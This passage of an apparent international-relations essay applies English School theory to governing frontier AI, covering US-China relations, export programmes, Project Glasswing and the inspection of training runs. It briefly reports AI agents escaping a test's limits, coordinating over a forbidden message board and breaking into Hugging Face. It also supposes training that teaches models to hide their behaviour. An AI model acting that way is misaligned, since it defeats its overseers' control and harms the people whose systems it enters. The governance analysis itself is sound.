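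The case is weakest on whether the United States and China want to manage AI jointly. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Hine discusses, opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A government that means this does not want to join a group of equals. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, García Herrero (2026) concluded in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither side intended to slow down. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests the same.

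Some evidence, however, suggests that joint management is possible. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the two leaders' agenda, and its full title adds not to count them out either. In China, the state magazine Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) asked whether the leading technological powers could compete and cooperate without their rivalry hardening into "domination or permanent confrontation". A government at least leaves itself room for a deal when it raises this question publicly.

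### Would other states accept it?

Bull thought that great powers could manage international society only if a large proportion of other states clearly accepted their role. He conceded that the resulting order favours the great powers and is in that sense unjust. But he wondered whether any order can do without guardians who have more at stake in it than everyone else, and suspected that removing one set of guardians would only bring in another.

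Most countries could not build a frontier system, so their acceptance may matter little at first. It could matter more later, because developers could move to a country outside the arrangement and the cost of reaching any given level of AI tends to fall. Some countries already have leverage. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but a Taiwanese company makes the most advanced ones, using Dutch machines.

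Bull named four conditions for acceptance, and the American–Chinese pair does poorly on most of them.

Castlereagh understood that great powers should not spell out their special position, because other states think of themselves as equals and resent formal ranks. The popular label "G2", for the United States and China, makes that position explicit. The Indian columnist Mihir Sharma wrote in Business Standard's *The birth of the G2?* (2026) that, for Trump at least, the age of the G2 had begun. In November 2026 Trump and Xi met President Putin of Russia in Shenzhen, at a summit nicknamed "Yalta 2.0" after the 1945 conference where three leaders discussed the future of Europe. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), found it "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling", since the three had agreed nothing of significance. The two leading AI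 powers are causing the resentment that a condominium would cause, even though they have not set one up.

Bull may have made this condition too strict. When states met in San Francisco in 1945 to found the United Nations, the Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, led an attempt to limit the great powers' veto. *Great Powers in World Politics* recounts that it failed, and the smaller states joined anyway. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is just as explicit about which states have privileges. States seem able to tolerate explicit inequality in a treaty that they helped to discuss and that offers them something in return.

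Great powers should also avoid acts that plainly cause disorder. Bull thought other states would put up with some injustice for the sake of order, but that great powers that provided neither order nor justice would soon lose their standing. By 1980 he believed this had happened, and in his essay *The Great Irresponsibles?* he criticized the two superpowers whose management he had described three years before.

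A similar charge would be easy to make over AI. Before the September summit, American officials planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and accuse Chinese laboratories of copying American models, as Imran Khalid reports in *Before Trump Meets Xi, Look at What China Just Gave BRICS* (2026). Yet Washington relaxed its own chip controls for the sake of a trade deal. The larger difficulty is that both governments would be asking others to forgo a technology that their own companies were developing as fast as they could. They would have a much better claim to be guardians if they slowed down first. If they do not, others may try to take the lead. *Non-traditional Security Leadership and Cooperation in the Face of Great Power Conflict* finds an opportunity for this in East Asia, where the great powers have behaved irresponsibly over non-traditional security threats.

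The third condition is that great powers meet some demands for just change. Bull's examples included economic justice for poor countries and "nuclear justice" for those without the bomb. The nearest equivalent now is access to AI, which China has made a point of offering. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's top diplomat proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation in June 2026, while the G7, a group of rich democracies, was discussing which "trusted partners" should have access to American models. In September Xi offered the BRICS countries, a bloc of emerging economies, an open-source AI zone, a cloud platform and an alliance for training engineers. Bull had already remarked in 1977 that China spoke as the champion of the Third World while behaving like a member of the great-power club.

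Sharing AI can satisfy a demand for justice but make restraint harder. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can take it back, and some of those who download it may want to misuse it. The leading powers could instead let poorer countries use models that stay on American or Chinese computers. That would be safer, but it would leave those countries dependent on a supplier who could cut them off. The nuclear bargain had a similar problem, because a civilian reactor can help a weapons programme, but inspectors can count fuel rods more easily than copies of a file.

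The pair does worst on the last condition, that great powers bring in the main secondary powers as junior partners. Bull had in mind Britain, France, West Germany and Japan. In 2026 the secondary powers mostly complained of being left out. Singh (2026), in *US-China Thaw*, described India as "frozen out", and García Herrero wrote that the rest of the world, including Europe, was not part of the conversation. The Star's *US hollows out G20 agenda* (2026) cited sources who said Washington saw the G20 summit in Miami, a meeting of the world's main economies, as a backdrop for Trump and Xi. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes how both powers have courted Southeast Asia, but each was recruiting its own partners.

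Countries in this position are looking for ways to depend less on the two powers. Business Standard's *The G2 illusion* (2026) urges India to strengthen its strategic autonomy, and Brookings argues that middle powers can keep some freedom of choice if they act together. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) sets out four scenarios such countries might have to prepare for. If some respond by building their own frontier systems, an agreement between Washington and Beijing will no longer be enough. The two powers could reduce that risk by offering the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and India a real say. Taiwan would be harder to include because Beijing does not recognize it as a state, although its factories matter more to frontier AI than those of any other secondary power.

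## The case for accepted American leadership

Joint management works only if the United States and China both want it. Otherwise, one of them might still keep order if enough other states accept it as leader. Ian Clark of Aberystwyth University worked out how such leadership could become an institution of international society alongside Bull's five. He had the United States in mind, but he was writing well before frontier AI, so applying his argument to AI goes beyond what he wrote.

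### From primacy to hegemony

In his 2008 lecture *World Order and Hegemony as an Institution of International Society*, Clark distinguished primacy from hegemony. Primacy means that one state has far more material power than any other, as the United States did at the time, with about a quarter of the world's economic activity and half of its military spending. Hegemony is a status that other states grant by recognising a state as their leader, in return for its bearing special responsibilities.

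Clark thought people had reacted to American primacy in two unhelpful ways. Some in Washington had treated it as a licence to act alone, which had failed and done great harm to the United States and others. Many people elsewhere considered it abnormal and were waiting for it to pass. But Clark warned that problems such as climate change and the spread of weapons of mass destruction needed collective action at once, and that by the time power was more evenly distributed, "it may well be too late".

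His alternative rests on an analogy with the great powers. International society has already turned inequality into an accepted institution, for instance by giving five states permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Clark argued that it might do the same for a single state. His article *Towards an English School Theory of Hegemony* (2009) adds that this would be no more paradoxical than treating war as an institution, as Bull did despite war's dangers. A state much stronger than the rest is also dangerous, and Clark wanted to tie its power to duties.

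To win acceptance, the leading state would have to meet much the same four conditions that Bull set for the great powers. Clark thought it would also need some support from the public in other countries, since the approval of governments was no longer enough. He stressed that no such hegemony existed in 2008. For one to emerge, the United States would have had to change direction and other states to accommodate it.

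Clark's theory competes with hegemonic stability theory, which was popular in the 1970s and 1980s and holds that order is most likely when one state is far more powerful than the rest. Loke explains in *The United States, China, and the Politics of Hegemonic Ordering* that the strongest state pays for public goods that keep the system stable because it gets an outsized share of the benefits. The economist Charles Kindleberger, for example, blamed the depth of the Great Depression partly on the lack of a country both able and willing to steady the world economy. Clark replied that a concentration of power guarantees nothing by itself, and thought recent American conduct had proved this.

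Clark also had to answer the objections of his own school. Most of the early English School thought an international society could exist only within a balance of power, and so saw hegemony as a threat to it, as Barry Buzan explains in his review *Hegemony in International Society by Ian Clark* (2012). Clark begins his reply in *How Hierarchical Can International Society Be?* by observing that most political systems are mixed, so a society without a ruler may still contain some authority.

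That reply does not fully answer Bull's worry, which was about power more than status. If a leader is strong enough to dictate, nobody can make it keep its side of the bargain. Clark's best answer is that legitimacy is part of power, because a leader that other states no longer accept finds it harder to get anything done. This answer holds as long as the leader needs followers. A state with a decisive advantage in AI might not need them, and then Bull's objection would stand.

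### The forms hegemony can take

Hegemony can take forms other than one state leading the whole world. Clark's *Hegemony in international society* (2011) examined three historical cases and found a different variant in each. The Concert of Europe was a collective hegemony, which the great powers exercised together. Britain's hegemony in the nineteenth century was singular, exercised by one state. The American order from 1945 to 1971 was also led by one state, but mainly within a coalition of its allies.

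The dollar shows how the American bargain worked. Under the Bretton Woods system, other countries tied their currencies to the dollar, and Washington promised to give foreign governments gold for their dollars at a fixed price. The United States enjoyed the advantages of issuing the world's main currency and accepted a duty that limited how many dollars it could safely create. In 1971 President Nixon stopped paying out gold. The United States still had the world's strongest economy, but it had dropped one of the duties of its position.

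Buzan thought Clark had successfully made the case for hegemony as a possible primary institution. Clark treats singular and collective hegemony as the ends of one spectrum, and global and coalitional hegemony as the ends of another. Buzan found that this brought out the detail of each case but produced a "fluid and multilayered" picture, much harder to grasp than a simple count of who has the most power. He also thought the book neglected the United States after 1971 and said too little about a future transition from one hegemony to another.

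The concept of hegemony is so flexible that, applied to AI, it risks covering almost any pattern of influence. Clark's definition provides a simple check, which is to ask who recognises an act of leadership and what responsibility the leader has accepted in exchange. However, recognition does not imply moral approval. Buzan points out that colonialism and slavery were once legitimate institutions of international society.

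### Why one leader might restrain AI

The argument for American leadership on AI begins with capacity. In *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration describes the United States as the global leader in data centre construction, computing hardware and models. A government in that position can begin to restrain frontier AI without a treaty. If it required every American developer to pass an outside safety test before starting a training run above a certain size, the rule would cover a large part of frontier development as soon as it took effect. Washington could then make the same test a condition of buying American chips or renting American computing services, so developers elsewhere would have to pass it or do without them.

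Clark's warning about waiting applies even more to AI than to the problems he had in mind. A balance of power may take years to form, and joint management depends on a rival's consent. If developers could build a dangerous system before either was in place, American leadership would be the only one of the three arrangements available in time.

A leader can also give up part of its lead to improve safety without falling behind, which equal competitors can't do. But the others will keep racing if they fear the leader, and recognition could reduce that fear. In the earlier model of two equal states, with the danger from each racer (*c*) at 2, both raced, partly because being left behind lowered a state's payoff by 6 (*d*). Suppose one state now leads and has accepted duties that the other believes it will keep. Being behind such a leader is less frightening, so suppose it lowers the follower's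 payoff by only 1.5. If the leader races, the follower gets −3.5 by holding back and −4 by racing, so it holds back. The danger to each state falls from 4 to 2.

With the same payoffs, the leader still gets 2 by racing alone and 0 by holding back, so it has no reason to stop. Acceptance can restrain the followers, but the leader will hold back only if its special responsibilities include limits on its own developers. Without those limits, American leadership would reduce the number of countries building frontier AI without slowing its development.

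### Exporting American AI

The Action Plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and calls for the United States to turn its advantage into "an enduring global alliance". The second phrase is closer to what Clark meant by hegemony, because an alliance, unlike dominance, depends on consent. The plan lists some work that could benefit other countries, such as evaluating the national security risks of frontier models and investing in biosecurity. It also aims to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. In hegemonic stability theory, by contrast, the leader tolerates much free-riding because it benefits, along with everyone else, from the order it maintains.

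The administration has tried to build the alliance through its export programme. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce invited groups of companies to offer complete packages of AI technology for sale abroad (*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). It received 78 applications (*Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion*, 2026), and in November it named the first 33 groups. By then officials were calling AI "super intelligence", or SI. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a "menu", and that the chosen sellers get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance.

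Foreign governments that buy from the American AI exports programme's menu will be customers, but buying does not amount to recognising American leadership. A ministry may choose an American system because it is the best one available and still reject any American right to set rules for AI. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft, instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway.

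The United States has offered its partners real benefits in return. At a summit in India in 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios announced plans to integrate partner countries' leading AI companies into the American packages. He also promised new financing and a technology corps within the Peace Corps to help with public services. These measures help other countries adopt AI but do not limit how American companies develop it.

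Scott and Pan (2026) report in *Allies and partners* that allies remain sceptical of American intentions. One fear is that Washington could force a diplomatic concession by using a "kill switch" to shut down an ally's AI systems. Governments from Brazil to Germany are therefore looking for ways to keep control of their own AI industries, although in early 2026 Scott and Pan still considered a real move away from American suppliers more a risk than a reality. Washington seems to have given the fear some basis by issuing an export controls directive on models made by the American company Anthropic. A contributor to Just Security's *Export Controls* page called the directive's breadth "unprecedented". Another contributor writes that the American shift away from rules-based export controls is leading India to hedge against relying on American technology.

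The previous administration had tried to lead differently. In January 2025 it proposed the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of worldwide rules on access to computing power. This came closer to setting terms for followers, but the followers had not agreed to them, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes a backlash from allies and partners. Trump withdrew the framework and has promoted exports instead, asking little of customers on safety.

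Scott and Pan propose something closer to Clark's bargain. They want exported systems to meet safety and security standards that the United States and its allies write together, and they recommend that Washington present itself as a reliable partner more than a superior one. They point out that dozens of states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 under American leadership, and think Washington owes its partners a similarly clear common purpose for AI. If the United States also applied the shared standards to its own laboratories, other countries would have a reason to accept both its products and its lead on safety.

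### Selective access through Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release. The model was unusually good at attacking software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers found them. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups, and said it would share what it learned with the industry.

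The programme became international in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model To India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries that gained access. 9to5Mac (2026) cites a report that NATO and the South Korean company Samsung were included. Anthropic required every newcomer to meet its security standards before gaining access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

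This comes closer to Clark's bargain than any other American conduct examined here. One party controlled something that others needed. It accepted a duty to help protect software that much of the world relies on, and organisations in many countries took part on its terms. Those terms also dealt with safety, which the export menu largely does not.

But the leader was a company, and those that recognised it were mostly companies and nonprofits. Anthropic says it worked with the American government before the June expansion, yet the company published the criteria and decided who met them. A country whose banks or hospitals were left out had no international body to appeal to. Its government also had no assurance that access would continue, because access depended on Anthropic's policy and American export rules. In Clark's theory, the duties belong to a state, which other states have at least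 some chance of holding to account.

Glasswing also governed release and use, but had no effect on building, because Anthropic had already trained the model. On 9 June 2026 the company put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with extra safeguards. The two months may have helped the people repairing software a great deal, but they did not reduce the dangers that arise before a release.

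### The refusal at Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 President Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then rejected regulation that would control or stifle it. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), an Indian agency report based on White House press pool notes, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation. Both report his promise that the United States would not allow such regulation.

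A state can reject global rules and still exercise hegemony. It might reasonably think that a UN treaty would be slow and weak, and offer a better rule of its own. The United States offered no such rule at Shenzhen. According to IANS, the pool's excerpts of the speech included no new executive action or legislative proposal. Trump claimed a very large special right by promising to block other countries' regulation as well as to stay out of it, and he named no particular duty that the United States would take on in return.

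There is also little sign that the other leaders accepted this claim. At the same gathering, President Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI security risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism that the two leaders agreed on.

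American policy has not been quite as dismissive in private. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and soon afterwards wrote that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the American Department of Justice. Yet in the same week, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Trump's Treasury secretary had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. This was an offer to accept a modest responsibility. Washington made it to its main rival, while other countries were left to rely on the Justice Department, over which they have no say.

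### China's bid for followers

Other states can compare the American offer with a Chinese one. Loke notes that Chinese officials reject the word "hegemony", which they take to mean coercion. But China is plainly seeking hegemony in Clark's sense, since it is looking for followers.

In July 2026 Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, and China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Roytburg reports that the organization began with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and that China presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". At APEC, Xi announced $20 million for regional cooperation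 in areas including digital technology.

Chinese companies have also released many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An article in Lawfare reports that these models accounted for less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, and for roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. These figures measure use on one platform, where customers presumably choose models mostly for their price and quality, so they are no better evidence of Chinese leadership than sales from the American menu are of American leadership.

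Clément Delangue's account to the Security Council showed more clearly what China can gain from open models. Delangue is the French head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's models had broken into its systems in the summer of 2026. He said that when his staff tried to defend the systems with closed American models, the safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. For countries that already fear an American kill switch, this was a reason to have a model that nobody else can turn off.

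China's responsibilities are not much more definite than America's. Xi said in Washington that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to develop and manage AI for good, and to keep it under human control. Clark would expect this language from a state seeking recognition. A hard commitment would have to bar Chinese developers from building certain systems, or let other countries check what they are building. Xi's offers at Shanghai, Washington and Shenzhen did neither.

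### A contest for recognition

The United States has a material lead in AI, although Chinese models are close enough that "primacy" describes some parts of the field better than others. It does not have hegemony over AI in Clark's sense, because few states have accepted an American right to set the terms for AI development, and Washington has not offered to limit its own developers in return. China has a formal organisation with 29 members, but their membership does not show that they would obey Chinese rules on frontier AI.

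Loke's study of East Asia describes this situation better than an account of one hegemon replacing another. She expected the United States and China to lead separate coalitions, seek approval from many of the same states, and cooperate where their interests coincided. India already has an AI partnership with the United States and access to Glasswing. It also belongs to BRICS, to which Xi has offered a shared AI zone. Loke distinguishes states that endorse a leader's role from those that acquiesce in it, resist it or contest it, and a country like India can do more than one of these at once.

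American relations with East Asia also suggest how Washington could earn more than acquiescence. After 1945, it gave its allies there security guarantees and access to markets. Later, Loke writes, it sought to reassure the region by signing the Southeast Asian states' Treaty of Amity and Cooperation and joining the East Asia Summit. Although it remained far stronger than its partners, it had committed some of that strength to keeping promises they cared about.

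With AI, the hardest promise concerns access. A leader can enforce safety terms on other countries only if it can withdraw chips or models from those that break them, and its allies fear that power as a kill switch. China's open models avoid this fear because Beijing cannot take them back, but this also means it cannot enforce safety terms on their users. Washington could keep the power to withdraw access but make it less threatening by giving its partners a vote on when to use it and applying the same rules to American laboratories. It would then have less freedom to use AI as leverage in disputes over trade or territory, and present policy gives little reason to think it wants to give up that freedom.

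## Minimal rules of coexistence or common standards for humanity

Whoever keeps order around frontier AI, whether two great powers or one accepted leader, needs some idea of what other states will agree to. Governments might accept only a few rules that keep them out of conflict with one another, or they might accept common standards for how every country builds AI and let others check their compliance. English School writers have argued over this kind of choice since the 1960s. They call the modest position pluralism and the ambitious one solidarism.

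### What pluralists and solidarists disagree about

Bull set out the two positions in his 1966 essay "The Grotian Conception of International Society". He asked whether states have enough solidarity to enforce the law together against a state that breaks it. Solidarists, following Grotius, think they do or could. Pluralists think states can agree only for certain minimum purposes, and that these do not include joint enforcement.

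*The English School in retrospect and prospect* (Wilson, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a symposium on Barry Buzan's introduction to the school, contrasts pluralist and solidarist societies of states. In a pluralist society, states recognise one another's sovereignty, stay out of one another's affairs and let each country decide what a good life is. In a solidarist society, a state's sovereignty depends on how it behaves, individuals have rights that outsiders may uphold, and states use force only for the common good.

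Bull had some sympathy with the solidarists, but he feared that acting on their principles in a divided world would undermine "those structures of the system, which might otherwise be secure". For example, in 1935 members of the League of Nations tried to enforce the law by imposing sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia. The sanctions were too weak to save Ethiopia, but they damaged the balance of power by helping to push Mussolini towards Hitler when Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany.

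Bull also lacked Grotius's reason for believing in solidarity. Grotius thought that natural law bound everyone, whatever their rulers had agreed to. Kingsbury argues in *A Grotian Tradition of Theory and Practice?* that Bull's modern outlook left him unable to follow Grotius on the nature of law. A modern solidarist therefore needs another reason for states to uphold common standards, and a shared danger might be one.

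Bull's views changed over time. Wheeler and Dunne argue in *Hedley Bull's pluralism of the intellect and solidarism of the will* that he became increasingly aware of the limits of his theory. He came to describe humanitarian intervention, the use of force to protect people from their own government, as "one of those subjects which we have constantly to reassess" (quoted in Maione de Souza, 2008, *Re-evaluating the Contribution and Legacy of Hedley Bull*).

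After the Cold War, the debate centered on humanitarian intervention. In *The Global Covenant* (2000), Robert Jackson defended pluralism as a moral position as well as a cautious one, because its rules allow people who disagree about how to live to share the world without one group governing the rest. He thought war between great powers was the worst threat to human life. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, he argued that, if one had to choose, unity among the great powers mattered more than humanitarian protection in any one country. He also opposed turning international society into an "enterprise" with a common purpose. He thought states should share rules without sharing a goal, much as drivers obey the same traffic rules on their way to different places.

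Nicholas Wheeler made the solidarist case in *Saving Strangers* (2000). In the 1970s most governments condemned Vietnam for invading Cambodia, although the invasion ended the mass killing there. By the 1990s, Wheeler argued, they had come to accept that the UN Security Council could authorise force against atrocities. He set four tests for a legitimate intervention: it must respond to a supreme emergency, be a last resort, use proportionate force, and be likely to leave the victims better off.

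Andrew Hurrell, in *On Global Order* (2007), wrote of the "moral failings of pluralism" but worried about what powerful states would do with solidarist principles. He distinguished consensual solidarism, in which states accept common standards freely, from coercive solidarism, in which some states impose them on others. He saw the move from consent to coercion as a new feature of liberal solidarism.

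### Solidarity without liberalism

Buzan thinks the debate over intervention made pluralism and solidarism look more opposed than they are. He treats them as two sides of a permanent tension, and he and others place them at the ends of a spectrum with many mixtures in between. States already combine sovereignty, a pluralist principle, with a good deal of solidarist cooperation on trade, human rights and the environment.

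Buzan also separates two kinds of solidarism. In the cosmopolitan kind, the moral claims of humanity rank at least as high as the laws states have made. In the state-centric kind, governments decide to go beyond coexistence and cooperate, for instance on climate change. He thinks that English School solidarists often draw their motives from the cosmopolitan kind but that almost all their practical proposals are state-centric.

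State-centric solidarism need not be liberal either. Hurrell's examples include the Holy Alliance, which the rulers of Russia, Austria and Prussia formed in 1815 and which he calls reactionary. The American and Chinese governments could likewise adopt a demanding common standard for AI laboratories without agreeing about democracy or human rights, though they would need to fear the same thing and accept roughly the same remedy. Such a standard might also suit governments that wanted to keep powerful AI away from their own citizens.

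How much a rule requires is therefore separate from how states uphold it. Governments can freely consent to a very intrusive rule, and a strong state can impose a simple one by force. Much of international life falls between the two. An essay published on E-International Relations cites Matthew Weinert's list of pressures that make states more alike, including conditions attached to aid and to membership of international organisations. In AI, the nearest equivalent would be making a safety test a condition of buying American chips.

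### The pluralist case for thin rules

Pluralist rules, which *System, Society and the World* (Murray, 2015) calls minimalist, can work between enemies because neither side has to approve of the other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, whose warships had been shadowing and sometimes hitting each other, signed an agreement on incidents at sea. Among other things, they agreed not to aim guns at each other's ships in mock attacks. They did not settle why either navy was in those waters or which country had the better system of government.

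A thin agreement on AI could work in a similar way. Each government would promise to warn the other at once if one of its AI systems escaped its control, to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and not to interfere with the other's data centres. Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, recommends diplomatic back-channels and networks of experts modelled on the "red phones" of the Cold War. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

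Thin rules also leave other countries free to make their own choices. *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) reported in August that the State Department had drafted a letter urging the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI to "choose deliberately" between the American and Chinese camps. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that each country had the right to choose its partners according to its own conditions and needs. This answer obviously serves China's interests, but it is also consistent with pluralism. A country forced into one camp may also stop talking to the other about accidents.

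Pluralists worry mainly that if states are asked for more, they may abandon the modest rules they were willing to keep. A government that hears a demand to inspect its laboratories may suspect a plan to steal its secrets or hold back its economy. Something like this happened in 1999, during the war NATO fought over Kosovo for humanitarian reasons. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called it a mistake, but Beijing suspended its talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation, which dealt with weapons that threatened far more people than the war did.

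Another pluralist argument is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so a single safety standard could lead every country to make the same mistake. Different national approaches give the world a chance to notice which ones fail. This is a good reason to be wary of a detailed worldwide rulebook, but it is weaker when one country's failure can harm others.

### The solidarist case for common standards

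The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped the limits of a test, coordinating through a message board they were not supposed to use. The House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), from the chair of a parliamentary committee, asked ministers what the incident meant for Britain's safety rules and whether voluntary promises from AI companies were still enough. The developer was American, but a legislator in another country had good reason to ask, because the agents had done their damage during a test, before anyone outside the company had chosen to use them.

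The break-in was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it undermines the idea that a country's AI development is a private matter until it exports something. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* argues that because the worst risks from AI can cross borders, a government may be unable to keep its own citizens safe without other governments' cooperation. This argument has recently become stronger. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, finds in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building the systems.

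A pluralist can reply that no sane government wants to lose control of its own AI, so each will supervise its laboratories without other states telling it to. The earlier model of two equal states suggests why this may not be enough. Each state that raced lowered both states' payoffs by *c*, but considered only its own loss. Suppose ten states share the danger and *c* is 2. A state that gains 4 by racing alone will do so because its own loss is only 2, although its decision causes total losses of 20 across the ten states. Even an honest, well-run state that judges the size of the risk correctly may therefore take a chance that the other nine would refuse.

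Few pluralists would object to a rule against harm that crosses borders. The International Court of Justice stated one in 1949, when it held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states. A state that breaks such a rule can apologise, pay compensation or suffer retaliation, but all these remedies come after the harm. They suit the hacking of a company better than an AI system that nobody can switch off, because such a system might leave no functioning government to pay or receive compensation.

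The solidarist case for common standards on AI appeals to each government's concern for its own people, whereas the case for humanitarian intervention depends on one country caring about strangers in another. This makes the AI case easier for states to accept in principle, but only those that believe in the danger will find it persuasive. In Cambodia and Rwanda, the deaths were evidence of the danger, but solidarists about AI are asking governments to accept intrusion to prevent something that has not happened.

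### Inspecting a training run in another country

Suppose a Chinese company begins a very large training run at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and American researchers suspect that the method teaches AI systems to hide what they are doing. The US government wants someone to inspect it. Now suppose instead that the data centre is in Texas and the worried officials are in Beijing. A rule has little chance of being adopted if either government would accept it in only one of these cases.

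International law bars American officials from exercising authority in China without its permission, so the choice depends first on what Beijing would allow. The options below run roughly from most pluralist to most solidarist.

| Arrangement | What China would give up | What the United States would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside | Nothing | That a large data centre exists, and roughly how much power it uses |
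| Notice of large runs | Some secrecy | The size and dates of the run, if China is truthful |
| Chinese inspectors using a shared method | Sole control over the standard | Whether the system passed, if Washington trusts the inspectors |
| Foreign inspectors by invitation | Sole control over who may look | Whether the run matches what China declared, and how the system behaves in tests |
| Inspection under threat | The right to refuse | Whatever China fails to hide |

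A pluralist would be comfortable with monitoring from outside a country and with notice of large training runs. Beijing remains responsible for what happens in Inner Mongolia, and Washington can ask questions and express concern. If Beijing replies that everything is in order, the matter ends, unless American officials think the danger is serious enough to threaten the balance of power.

A solidarist would think this answer inadequate, because no one can tell from the electricity bill or the start date whether the system deceives its makers. Someone has to test the model and read the records of its training. A consensual solidarist would try to get China to let its own inspectors do this by a method both countries had approved, or to invite foreign inspectors. A coercive solidarist would be prepared to punish China if it refused.

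Arms control shows that rivals can move well beyond minimal rules without becoming friends. In 1972 the superpowers relied on satellites to check their missile agreements and promised not to interfere with each other's. In 1987, while still ideological opponents, they signed a treaty banning their intermediate-range missiles and agreed to let inspectors in. American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Pluralists were right that such states begin with thin rules, but any who concluded that the rules must stay thin were wrong.

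AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. An inspector at a missile factory's gate could measure a crate without learning much about the missile's design. An inspector who tests a model may learn how its makers trained it, and anyone who copies the model's files has the whole product. China might agree to let foreign inspectors send test questions to a model kept on Chinese machines and receive only the results. But the developer could submit a model that was safer than the one it was using.

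Timing would be another difficulty. The inspectors at Votkinsk could wait for finished missiles to leave the factory, but an AI inspector who waits for a finished model may come too late if risks arise during development. An arrangement would have to include tests at agreed points in the training run, and perhaps checks on how the company uses its unfinished models for its own research. These measures would be much more intrusive than counting data centres, and companies in both countries would object for commercial reasons even if their governments were willing.

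### Where thin rules are enough

A minimal rule works best when governments want the same outcome and one of them can keep its promise without supervision. False alarms are the clearest case. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Beijing could mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. A prompt warning from Washington might prevent retaliation, so Washington would want to send one. Beijing would need some evidence that the warning was true, such as a record of the agent's actions, but not a permanent inspector in California.

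Minimal rules can also cover some military uses of AI. A government can order its own officers never to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons, and American and Chinese leaders have spoken of keeping such decisions under human control. Neither government can easily verify the other's compliance, but each has its own reason to comply, since a machine that started a nuclear war by mistake would endanger the country that owned it. The rule is less reliable for smaller weapons, because a faster machine might win a battle.

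Misuse of AI by terrorists falls between minimal rules of coexistence and common standards for humanity. All governments would like to keep terrorists from making a pathogen, and can cooperate against them as they do against hijackers. But nobody can recall a model once it is published, so every government has an interest in how the others regulate release. Governments might settle for a short list of dangerous abilities that no published model may have, and leave each state to enforce it.

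Thin rules fall short when a state allows unsafe AI development at home. Outsiders cannot see the danger, and the government responsible may have decided that the risk is worthwhile. Other states need to know something about what happens in the laboratory, but they do not necessarily need their own officials there. For example, Chinese inspectors could carry out most of the inspections in Inner Mongolia if American experts had helped to design the tests and had reason to trust the results. AI safety therefore seems to require that governments give up some of their freedom to decide what is safe enough. Whether they must also admit foreign inspectors depends on how far they trust one another's inspectors, and Washington and Beijing currently have little reason for such trust.

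### The Manchester Compact

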